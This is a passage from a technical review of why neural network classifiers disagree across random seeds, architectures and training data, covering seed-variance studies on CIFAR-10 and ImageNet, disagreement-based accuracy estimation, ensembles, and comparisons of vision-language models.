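| Art | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

The networks trained on photographs are 33% accurate on cartoons, but they disagree on only 21% of them, so a developer who used disagreement to estimate error would conclude that they are 79% accurate. The networks have mostly learned the same wrong answers. Pretraining often brought the disagreement rate closer to the error rate. Without it, networks trained on cartoons had 69% error on art but only 42% disagreement.

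A more robust method uses labels from the familiar data as a reference. *Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Moniri, 2023) describes how researchers plotted the agreement between pairs of networks on shifted images against their agreement on familiar ones. The points formed a line close to the one for accuracy. The agreement line requires no labels, so it can be used in place of the accuracy line.

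Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 70% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of familiar images agree on 50% of the new ones. A network with 85% accuracy on familiar images should then have about 60% accuracy on the new ones. This method requires agreement and accuracy to follow the same line, but they don't have to be equal. Unlabelled images are enough to check whether agreement forms a line, but checking whether accuracy follows it requires labels.

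A single network is enough to estimate accuracy if its confidence is calibrated, because its average confidence then equals its accuracy. Calibration and accuracy estimation are so closely related that *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) adapts methods for one to the other. Kirsch and Gal describe a variant by Garg and colleagues (2022), which uses labelled familiar images to set a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it matches the error rate. The share of new images below the same threshold is the estimated error rate for those images. This method was more accurate than plain disagreement in Garg and colleagues' tests, but it also became less reliable as the images grew less familiar.

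Because two ordinary training runs may make the same mistakes, other researchers train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed classifier on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic can differ on many new inputs while matching on the familiar ones, the familiar data do little to determine the right answers on the new inputs. The difference between the two disagreement rates, called disagreement discrepancy, is used to calculate an upper limit on the classifier's error. This limit assumes that the critic disagrees with the classifier at least as much as the true labels do.

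Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that where old and new data overlap, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the classifier on similar inputs. They estimate the overlap with a model trained to tell the two datasets apart, and no longer train the critic to disagree there. On a wide range of benchmarks, this gave better estimates of the error, and the limit remained reliable.

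*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that existing losses for training the critic do not always lead to the greatest disagreement when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. The paper also tests a replacement loss for detecting changes in the data that harm a classifier's accuracy. On patient records with five levels of heart disease, the new loss detected these changes better at every sample size tested, and the 95% confidence intervals of the old and new methods did not overlap.

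## Whether a more accurate run is a better model: evidence from thousands of repeated trainings

When an image classifier is trained many times with the same recipe, the run with the highest test accuracy is usually no better than the others on new images. Its lead comes mostly from luck with borderline images. The evidence for this is strong on CIFAR-10 and fairly good on ImageNet. This pattern doesn't hold for short or unstable training, or for test images unlike the training images.

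In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 10,000 times, changing only the seed, and accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that a gap of this size can be an argument for publishing a new method at a selective conference.

### The same network, 60,000 times

Jordan trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 for four lengths of time, with 60,000 runs for each. The shortest length was zero, so those runs tested the random starting weights.

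| Passes through the data | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Best run minus worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs, mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. Picking one of those seeds would seem to remove more than a tenth of the network's errors.

To test whether such a lead carries over to other images, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves. A truly better network should be ahead on both. After short training, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but after 64 epochs this relationship had almost disappeared. The best quarter of runs on the first half were an estimated 0.26 points above average there (by a normal approximation), but only 0.02 points above average on the second half. The best run on the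 first half was not above average on the second.

### Independent errors

Jordan's explanation is that a fully trained network's errors on different images are nearly independent. Given how often runs in general misclassify each image, knowing that a particular run got one image wrong barely helps predict whether it got another wrong.

After 64 epochs, 36.2% of runs labelled one CIFAR-10 test image correctly, and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two results are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

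Under this hypothesis, a run's test accuracy is the average of 10,000 coin tosses, one per image, where each coin has its own bias. The variance formula given earlier predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and Jordan observed 0.149. A common simplification gives every image the same 5.6% chance of error. This overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5, because most images have almost no chance of error and so add almost nothing to the variance.

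### Separating luck from quality

A network's true accuracy is its accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the same source as the test set. If errors were exactly independent, luck would average out over enough images and all runs would have practically the same true accuracy. Any spread beyond what independent coin tosses would produce is therefore a sign that the runs differ in true accuracy.

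Jordan uses this excess to estimate how much true accuracy varies. As before, $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. Let $\text{err}_i$ be 1 if a particular run gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The variance of test accuracy across runs has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{test accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(\text{err}_i, \text{err}_j)$$

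The first part is luck on individual images. The second is positive if runs that fail on one image also tend to fail on others. Subtracting the first part and rescaling slightly gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of true accuracy:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{test accuracy}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

For the 64-epoch runs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.033 points, so the variance in test-set accuracy is about 20 times the variance in true accuracy. For the 4-epoch runs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.52 points, so some of these networks really were better than others. Their test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, whereas independent errors would produce only 0.22.

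Jordan also trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet. Their test-set accuracy averaged 71.0% with a standard deviation of 0.118 points, and Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of their true accuracy is 0.034 points. This estimate is less certain than the one for CIFAR-10 because the variance measured from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 4.5%, and the part Jordan attributes to differences in true accuracy is only about 8% of that variance. By a normal approximation, the standard deviation of true accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05 points, which is still less than half the standard deviation on the test set.

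### Predicting the spread from the error rate

For two-class problems, Jordan derives the spread from the average error rate alone, assuming class-wise calibration. Take the images that a share $q$ of runs put in class A. Whichever class an image belongs to, its right-or-wrong result has variance $q(1-q)$. As the earlier proof showed, calibration makes the average error on these images $2q(1-q)$, exactly twice as much. Averaging over all $n$ test images, and ignoring the small differences in true accuracy, gives

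$$\text{Var}(\text{test accuracy}) \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

With 2% error on 10,000 images, for example, the standard deviation would be 0.1 points.

Jordan tested the formula on two-class tasks made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways. The predicted and observed standard deviations agreed closely ($R^2$ = 0.996). So a developer with a two-class problem can estimate the noise between runs after training once, provided the votes are calibrated.

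With $k$ classes, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance, $\text{error}/(nk)$. For the 64-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, this limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the observed value. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is too low to be useful, and the ImageNet votes examined earlier also weren't calibrated.

The error rate alone doesn't determine the spread between runs in a ten-class problem. Jordan weakened the CIFAR-10 recipe by removing either 80% of the training images or data augmentation. Accuracy fell to about 87.5% in both cases, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation.

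### Replications and independent evidence

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), also by Jordan, repeats the measurement with a different network and a much faster recipe. Each of six settings had 10,000 runs. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.116 to 0.157 points on the test set but only 0.018 to 0.037 points for true accuracy. These runs lasted at most 20 epochs, a length at which runs of Jordan's earlier recipe still differed much more in true accuracy. The size of the true differences apparently depends on how close training has come to its final result rather than on the number of epochs.

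In the same experiments, averaging each network's predictions over several altered copies of a test image lowered the variance and raised accuracy, but it also made the votes less well calibrated.

Evidence from other researchers is older and less precise. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares 50 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their seed. Their accuracies on ImageNet varied about as much as they would if errors fell randomly among the runs (p = 0.20), although pairs of runs disagreed on 16% of the images. The result was similar for 30 larger networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model (p = 0.47), where pairs disagreed on 6.4%. Fifty runs are too few to detect excess variation as small as Jordan's estimate, so these results are consistent with that estimate but could not have confirmed it.

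The newest large study, Coakley and Gundersen's *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), trained ResNets and vision transformers in 28 combinations of classifier and dataset, with 100 seeds each. It measured the spread in accuracy but did not separate luck from quality. The accuracies were compatible with a bell curve in 16 combinations and deviated mildly from one in ten others. A sum of many independent coin tosses would have this shape, but so could real differences in quality. Neither larger networks nor more accurate ones had a smaller spread.

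Coakley and Gundersen treat a wide spread as a lack of robustness and warn about unusually bad runs. If Jordan's result applies to their networks, many of those runs scored badly on the test set only by chance and would do about as well as the rest on new images. Applying Jordan's estimator to the 100 runs of each combination would help settle this.

### Where lucky seeds are really better

These are Jordan's estimates for the standard cases and the exceptions:

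| Network | Test data | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, 64 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-9, 4 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-V2 (new photographs meant to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ResNet-18 | ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 0.181 |
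| ResNet-18 | ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 0.257 |
| BERT-Base | Paraphrase task | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | Paraphrase task | 2.08 |

Too large a step size can also create real differences in accuracy between runs. On CIFAR-10, doubling the best step size raised the spread in test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the estimated variance of true accuracy fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best step size is generally the largest one that does not cause such an increase.

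The two BERT rows are for language models that Jordan fine-tuned 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Fine-tuning the larger model is unstable, and its test accuracy varied by more than 15 points. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports similar instability on small datasets, where some runs did little better than always giving the most common answer.

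Researchers disagree about whether to select seeds. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that developers can and should optimise the seed like any other training setting, by keeping the run that does best on validation data. This helps to avoid failed runs with BERT-Large, but with BERT-Base, the best 15% of seeds on the validation data were only 0.09 points above average on the test data. The benefit would be even smaller for a fully trained image classifier, and the selected run's validation accuracy would overstate its quality.

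Shifted test images are a different kind of exception, because the training itself is stable. The ResNet-18 networks that are nearly equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs differ noticeably on sketches. Among 50 runs, we would expect two to have true accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch more than a point apart. ImageNet accuracy barely predicts which runs do better on sketches. ImageNet-R accuracy predicts this somewhat better ($R^2$ = 0.14), perhaps because ImageNet-R also contains many sketch-like images. The 50 ResNet-50s in the *Underspecification* study varied even more on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points compared with 0.1 on the originals.

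Jordan does not know why shifted images have this effect, but research on language models offers a possible reason. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) had already split the variance of accuracy into the same two parts. They found that on test sets designed to probe a particular weakness, most of the variance came from the covariance between examples. The examples in such a test set resemble each other, so a run that fails on one tends to fail on many.

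McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) report an extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and every run was 83.6% to 84.8% accurate on the standard test. On pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", the second does not follow, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Classifying sketches may similarly require a few skills that ordinary photographs hardly require, but nobody has shown this for the ImageNet networks.

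Networks with nearly equal accuracy can also differ widely in how well they resist small changes to an image. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) counted the images for which they could prove that no tiny alteration would change a network's label. Ten networks for handwritten digits had accuracies within a few hundredths of a point of their 99.47% average, partly because training stopped at a fixed accuracy. Yet the share of images with such a proof had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points across networks. Le and Cao then repeated Jordan's split test with this measure. For the digits, the correlation between the two halves was at least 0.97, so networks that scored high on one half also tended to score high on the other. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, but this figure is very uncertain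 because the test used only ten networks and 50 images per half.

### Equally good on average, different on a given image

Jordan's result concerns averages over many images. The true accuracies of two 64-epoch CIFAR-10 runs typically differ by less than 0.05 percentage points, but two such runs give different labels to about 5% of the test images. Only 36.2% of runs correctly label the first of the two example images above. Changing the seed changes which images the classifier gets wrong, with little effect on its true accuracy.

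Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, draw the same distinction for a fine-tuned language model. On a task with pairs of questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across five seeds, but two runs gave different answers to about 4% of the pairs.

The evidence is less reassuring for groups of images within the test set. Jordan's estimator averages the covariance over all pairs of images, so positive and negative values can cancel out. If one seed made a network better at cats and worse at dogs, and another did the reverse, the estimated spread of true accuracy could still be near zero. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes a trade-off of this kind, in which the order of the training data in a single epoch was enough to shift accuracy from one group of people to another with little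 effect on overall accuracy.

Accuracy varies more by chance on small groups than on large ones. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), face classifiers with different seeds and settings had overall accuracies between 92.05% and 93.17%, but their accuracies for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those last two figures match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52. If the group had only 52 images, the highest and lowest accuracies differ by just five correct answers, and a model that did well on this group might not do so on new faces.

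## Comparing models with different designs and training data

When two ImageNet networks differ only in their random seed, exactly one of them is right on 8% to 9% of the test images. For networks with different designs, this share rises to between 10% and 15%. For networks trained on different data with different objectives, it can reach 23%, even if their accuracy is the same. All of these pairs still fail on the same images more often than they would if their errors were independent.

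This is why two well-known studies can seem to contradict each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) emphasizes how similar ImageNet models are, while *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) emphasizes how different they can be.

### Sixty-six models that fail together

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet models. For each of the 2,145 pairs, they measured raw agreement, the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models' mistakes were independent, this share would average 62%, but it averaged 85%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. On average, exactly one model was therefore right on 15% of the images, compared with the 38% expected if mistakes were independent.

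The overlap is even clearer across all 66 models, whose average accuracy was 75.6%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. If their errors were independent, the chance that all 66 would get a given image right would be about one in 100 million.

A mix of easy and hard images explains only part of the similarity between models. Suppose every model gets the easy images right and errs independently on the others. About 65% of the images would then have to be easy to produce the observed error rate and similarity, and practically no image would be misclassified by all 66 models. In fact, 4.7% of the images were misclassified by all 66, so these images must have something else in common. Wrong or ambiguous labels are one likely cause. Mania and colleagues likewise note that mistakes on the harder images are not independent.

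The order in which networks learn examples may also affect how much they disagree. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) found that networks of different designs start by learning the same examples, and the more powerful network may then learn more. This similarity in order was strongest among networks of the same design. It disappeared on some synthetic datasets, so it depends on the data as well as the networks.

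Mania and colleagues wanted to explain why years of testing on the same images had not made ImageNet results misleading. Each new model tested is another chance for a score to be too high by luck. But if two models fail on the same images, the same luck affects both scores, so testing the second adds little risk. In the worst case, where the models' test results are independent, a standard calculation shows that about 257,000 models can be tested before the risk that any measured accuracy is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for the observed similarity between models raises that number about fourfold.

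The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10. Twenty networks designed by automatic search averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 97.5% of the images. Most of that agreement comes from high accuracy, because it would be 93.8% even if the networks' errors were independent. Kappa is again about 0.6.

### Equal accuracy, different training

The 66 models differ in accuracy as well as in design, and an accuracy gap forces some disagreement by itself. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues removed most of this effect. They trained or collected 82 models and restricted the main comparison to those with an ImageNet accuracy of 74% to 78%. They compared each one with the same base model, a ResNet-50 that is 76.5% accurate, and sorted the models by what set them apart from it:

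- Reinitialisation changes only the random starting weights.
- Hyperparameters are training settings such as step size, weight decay and dropout.
- Architecture is the design of the network, for example a vision transformer instead of a ResNet.
- The training objective is what training rewards. SimCLR, for instance, first learns to match differently altered copies of the same photograph, without using labels.
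- Training data means a different and usually much larger collection of images.

Their appendix lists the correctness disagreement between each model and the base ResNet-50. The kappas in the last column are calculated from those figures and the accuracies.

| What differs from the base model | Models | Correctness disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 8.5% | 0.76 |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 |
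| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Training objective | 2 | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 |
| Training data | 4 | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 |

The figure for starting weights is close to the 8.9% calculated earlier for the ImageNet runs of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Most hyperparameter changes add little to it. A different architecture adds more, although 16 of the 17 designs stay below 13% and the other, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, reaches 14.7%.

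The upper half of this ranking is better supported than the lower half. Only two models represent a change of objective, and both lie inside the range for architecture. The training-data group has only four members, which differ widely:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correctness disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet | 77.9% | 12.5% |
| CLIP-S | Images with captions, then a classifier fitted to ImageNet labels | 75.7% | 16.9% |
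| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Images with captions | 76.6% | 21.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Images with captions | 75.5% | 23.0% |

CLIP and ALIGN learn to match images with the text that accompanies them on the web. In zero-shot use, each model classifies photographs without training on ImageNet's labelled images. It compares a photograph with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and outputs the class whose text fits best.

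More data alone doesn't seem to produce much disagreement. The ViT-S/16 trained on more labelled images disagrees less with the ResNet-50 than the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet does. The three models with the most disagreement differ from the ResNet-50 in data, objective and architecture, and two of them also produce labels in a different way. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are partly nested, since a new objective usually requires a new architecture and new settings. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the 23% is due to the data.

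How a model chooses a label probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In the appendix, versions of CLIP-L and ALIGN with classifiers fitted to ImageNet labels have kappas of 0.48 and 0.47 with the ResNet-50, compared with 0.40 and 0.37 for the zero-shot versions. Kappa is higher for the fitted versions even though they are about 85% accurate and a gap in accuracy tends to lower kappa.

### More overlap than chance, and still thousands of differences

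Mania and colleagues compare pairs of models with a hypothetical pair whose errors are independent, while Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compare them with two models trained with the same recipe. The errors of most real pairs overlap more than those of the hypothetical pair but less than those of the same-recipe pair.

Even the ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN share more errors than they would by chance. Exactly one of them is right on 23% of the 50,000 validation images, or about 11,500. That is well below the 36% expected if their errors were independent, but almost three times the 8.5% for two runs of the ResNet-50 recipe. The ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both wrong on another 12.5% of the images, where their labels may match or differ, so churn must lie between 23% and 35.5%.

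Measured disagreement also depends on which models are compared. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that the best ImageNet models had long been trained in similar ways, mostly by supervised learning on ImageNet. The 2019 collection probably had no models like CLIP or ALIGN, which appeared in 2021. Its average correctness disagreement of 15% is slightly above the table's range for architecture, but unequal accuracies probably explain much of that.

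*ImageNet-X* labels ImageNet photographs by features such as pose and colour, and uses these labels to study 2,200 models. It found consistent types of failure regardless of architecture, objective or training procedure. But models that share a weakness, such as doing badly on objects in unusual poses, can still misclassify different images.

### Two 76% models that reach 83% together

High correctness disagreement could mean that two models have learned different things, or only that both have low confidence and predict different classes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by combining pairs of models into ensembles. They first rescaled each model's scores so that its confidence better matched its accuracy, then averaged the two models' outputs and took the highest-scoring class as the prediction.

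Together, the ResNet-50 (76.5%) and zero-shot ALIGN (75.5%) were 83.4% accurate. Two ResNet-50 networks with different starting weights reached only 77.3%.

The five groups of images introduced earlier help to explain the difference. The ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both right on about 64.5% of the images, and exactly one is right on another 23%. If averaging picked the right model on half of the disputed images, the ensemble would be 76% accurate, no better than its members. To reach 83.4%, it must get roughly four fifths of them right. For the two ResNet-50 networks, the share is only about three fifths. (Both estimates ignore the few images on which averaging produces an answer that neither model gave, or overturns one that both got right.)

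Averaging can favour the right model only if that model tends to be more confident than the wrong one. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that when only CLIP-S was right, it was usually much more confident than the ResNet-50, and the reverse held when only the ResNet-50 was right. Two ResNet-50 networks showed no such difference. CLIP-S and the ResNet-50 therefore each have information about certain images that the other lacks, whereas two runs of one recipe differ mostly on images where neither clearly favours one label.

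Part of the information the ResNet-50 adds may concern ImageNet's labels rather than the content of the images. Unlike zero-shot ALIGN, the ResNet-50 was trained on those labels, which reflect how ImageNet's annotators use each class name. With a classifier fitted to ImageNet labels, ALIGN is 84.7% accurate, and averaging its predictions with the ResNet-50's raises this only to 85.5%. The small gain is not conclusive, because averaging with a much weaker model also adds errors.

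CLIP-S is better evidence that the training images matter too. Its classifier was fitted to the same ImageNet labels as the ResNet-50, and its accuracy of 75.7% is close to the ResNet-50's. Combining the two models still raises accuracy to 80.4%, about four points above either alone.

In another experiment, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the models' features, the numbers a network computes just before the class scores. They trained a linear classifier on a random half of the features from each of two models. With ResNet-50 and CLIP-S, this classifier was more accurate than one trained on all the features of either model. They then ranked each pair's pooled features by how varied they were and counted how many a classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy. It needed 2,304 features for two ResNet-50 networks, 1,392 for pairs with different architectures, and 512 for pairs with different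 training data.

### Where CLIP and ResNet-50 specialise

CLIP-S tends to do better on human-made things, while the ResNet-50 does better on nature. This is easy to see when the classes are in numerical order, because animals fill most of ImageNet's first 300 classes and objects and buildings fill most of the range from 500 to 900. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with an EfficientNet, which has a different design but was trained on the same images. They found some specialisation but no such division between groups of classes.

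The suspected cause is CLIP's training data, which its makers collected independently of ImageNet. A comparison with SimCLR supports this, because both models learn by matching pairs yet differ from each other in the same way, between nature and human-made things. But their architectures also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data.

Giving the ResNet-50 more weight on nature classes and CLIP-S more weight on the others raised accuracy only from 80.42% to 80.45%, a gain of fewer than 15 images. Through the models' confidence, plain averaging had apparently already used most of the information about which model is better on which classes.

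Ordinary ImageNet models also have narrower specialities. In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) compared 466 random pairs drawn from 301 public models. Even a model up to 20 percentage points less accurate than its partner was right where the partner was wrong on about 2% of all validation images. These images were concentrated in a few classes, and the classes with the most of them were almost twice as similar in meaning as ImageNet classes are on average. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this clustering, but the paired models also differed in accuracy, and the study did not compare them with repeated runs of one recipe.

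### Errors that another model corrects

When one model correctly classifies an image that another gets wrong, the two have not necessarily learned different things. *Analyzing the Relations of Misclassified Inputs Between Models* (Shavit, 2022) reports that one ImageNet model can correctly classify more than 15% of the images that another model of similar accuracy gets wrong. Shavit sees this as a reason to combine two or more architectures.

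But 15% is no more than a second training run of the same model corrects. In the ImageNet experiments of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, the first run mislabeled 24% of the images. A second run of the same recipe correctly labeled about 19% of those, or 4.5% of all images. For the two ResNet-50 networks above, the figure is about 17%. Zero-shot ALIGN corrects about 47% of the ResNet-50's errors, far more than a new seed can explain.

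*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) compares the effects of changing the method and changing the seed in fine-grained recognition, such as telling bird species apart. The study trained several models with each of several methods and counted how many models labelled each image correctly. All the methods failed on some of the same images. This group of hard images was smaller for a mix of methods than for a comparable collection of models from a single method, so changing the method had an effect beyond that of changing the seed.

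### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies include multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 31,250 ImageNet images from 625 classes. Annotators had relabelled the images and could give each more than one label. Accuracy on the new labels ranged from 47.9% for PaliGemma 2, a multimodal language model, to 90.0% for EVA-02, a supervised vision transformer. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five multimodal language models, at 82.4%.

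Kisel and colleagues compared the models' weaknesses by calculating each model's accuracy on each class, then correlating these accuracies between models. The models fell into three groups. Those trained with ImageNet labels were very similar to one another. CLIP-like models, which match images with texts, were also close to each other and moderately similar to the first group. The multimodal language models resembled the other models least.

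DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, appears in two of these groups. One version gives each image the most common label among the most similar labelled ImageNet photographs, and its results resemble those of the supervised models. Another version compares images with text, and its results resemble those of the CLIP-like models. The two versions also differ in size, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the earlier sign that the source of the labels matters as well as the source of the images.

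Mistakes in ImageNet's labels may create some of the disagreement between these groups. On 1,894 images, the annotators chose a single label that differed from the original one. GPT-4o matched the new label on 38% of these images and EVA-02 on 27%. Where the old and new labels agreed, EVA-02 matched them on 96% of images and GPT-4o on 86%. A supervised network can apparently learn ImageNet's labelling patterns, including its errors, while a model trained on other data has less opportunity to learn them.

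Even a single network can give the same image different labels depending on how the label is read out. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, classified ImageNet images with the image-text model SigLIP 2 in two ways. Matching images to text gave 85.1% accuracy, and finding the nearest labelled training images gave 86.6%. On some classes, one method was more accurate than the other by 30 to 50 percentage points.

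Changing only the wording of the text also changes which images the same network labels correctly. The best of eight templates was 84.5% accurate, but at least one of the eight was right on 92.0% of the images. So for at least 7.4% of the images, the best template was wrong and another was right. Results for the class "polecat" suggest that some of these corrections are luck. The template for origami was right on 84% of the polecat images and the next best on 52%, although ImageNet has no origami polecats and only about a third of its polecat labels are correct.

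Always picking the best answer from all the templates and nearest-neighbour settings tested would give 95.6% accuracy. This figure is a poor measure of the information the methods capture, because it includes every lucky guess. When Volkov and colleagues used a simple rule to choose between the two methods without seeing the answer, accuracy rose by only about 0.4 points. The ResNet-50 and ALIGN ensemble is stronger evidence that models capture different information, because it made its predictions without the true labels.

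Models from different developers may also produce correlated results. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. On the main benchmark, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. A weighted vote of all 17 was 86.7% accurate, only 0.4 percentage points above the best single model, although two very weak models may have lowered the vote's accuracy.

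One possible reason is that some of the models share parts. Of the five multimodal models that Kisel and colleagues tested, PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-OneVision use the same SigLIP network to process images, and Qwen3-VL uses its successor, SigLIP 2. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues matched models by accuracy, but none of these newer studies did, and the GPT-4o version in the comparison dates from August 2024. It is therefore still unclear how much the strongest current models would disagree at equal accuracy.

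## Which images change label

Networks disagree mostly on images that they classify with low confidence. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, at least two thirds of the images on which eight networks disagreed were among the 16% with the lowest confidence. People also disagree about many such images, but no study appears to have measured how much churn is a switch between two acceptable labels.

### Confidence and the distance between predictions

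Bhojanapalli and colleagues measure a network's confidence on an image by its margin, the probability of the first choice minus that of the second. Let two models give class $j$ the probabilities $p_j$ and $q_j$, with margins $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_q$. According to their lemma, the labels can differ only if

$$\sum_j |p_j - q_j| \;\geq\; \min(\gamma_p, \gamma_q)$$

The left side is the distance between the two probability vectors. The proof is short and gives a slightly stronger result. Suppose the first model chooses class $a$ and the second chooses class $b$. Then $p_a - p_b$ is at least $\gamma_p$, and $q_b - q_a$ is at least $\gamma_q$. Adding the two and regrouping gives

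$$(p_a - q_a) + (q_b - p_b) \;\geq\; \gamma_p + \gamma_q$$

If two networks label an image differently, the distance between their probabilities must be at least the sum of their margins. A second network's probabilities must therefore be at least the first network's margin away from the first network's probabilities before the label can differ.

The cat picture from the first section had probabilities of 53.5% for cat, 43.8% for dog and 2.7% for chicken, a margin of 0.097. Here are three possible second models:

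| Cat, dog, chicken | Margin | Distance from the first model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, 45%, 3% | 0.07 | 0.03 | cat |
| 43.8%, 53.5%, 2.7% | 0.097 | 0.194 | dog |
| 99%, 0.8%, 0.2% | 0.982 | 0.91 | cat |

In the first row, the distance is smaller than either margin, so the label must be the same. In the second row, the distance equals the sum of the margins, the smallest value that allows a different label. In the third row, the distance is much larger, but the label doesn't change because the extra probability went to the class that was already ahead.

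An image's label can change between runs even when both predictions are confident. If one run gives 95% to cat, 4% to dog and 1% to chicken, and another gives 5% to cat, 93% to dog and 2% to chicken, the label changes from cat to dog although both margins are close to 0.9. The distance between the two predictions is 1.80, near the maximum of 2. The lemma does not rule out such changes or show how common they are.

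*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) suggests that networks rarely disagree on CIFAR-10 images they label with high confidence. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families of designs, and all eight gave the same label to 83.5% of the test images. On 84% of the images, the networks' average probability for their own first choice was above 95%. Disagreement on these images, measured by the entropy of the eight votes on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged only 0.009. A single dissenting network gives an image a score of 0.16, so at most about 6% of the confidently labelled images had any dissent. The networks therefore disagreed on at least 70% of the remaining images.

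### Images that every model gets right or wrong

For most ImageNet validation images, changing the model does not change whether the answer is correct. In *Trivial or Impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues compared 13 variants of a ResNet-18 recipe. Some differed only in starting weights or GPU arithmetic, while others had a different design or half the training images. They also compared 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, CLIP and a network trained to resist deliberately altered images. The table also includes the 66 models from Mania and colleagues in the previous section.

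| Models compared | All right | All wrong | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
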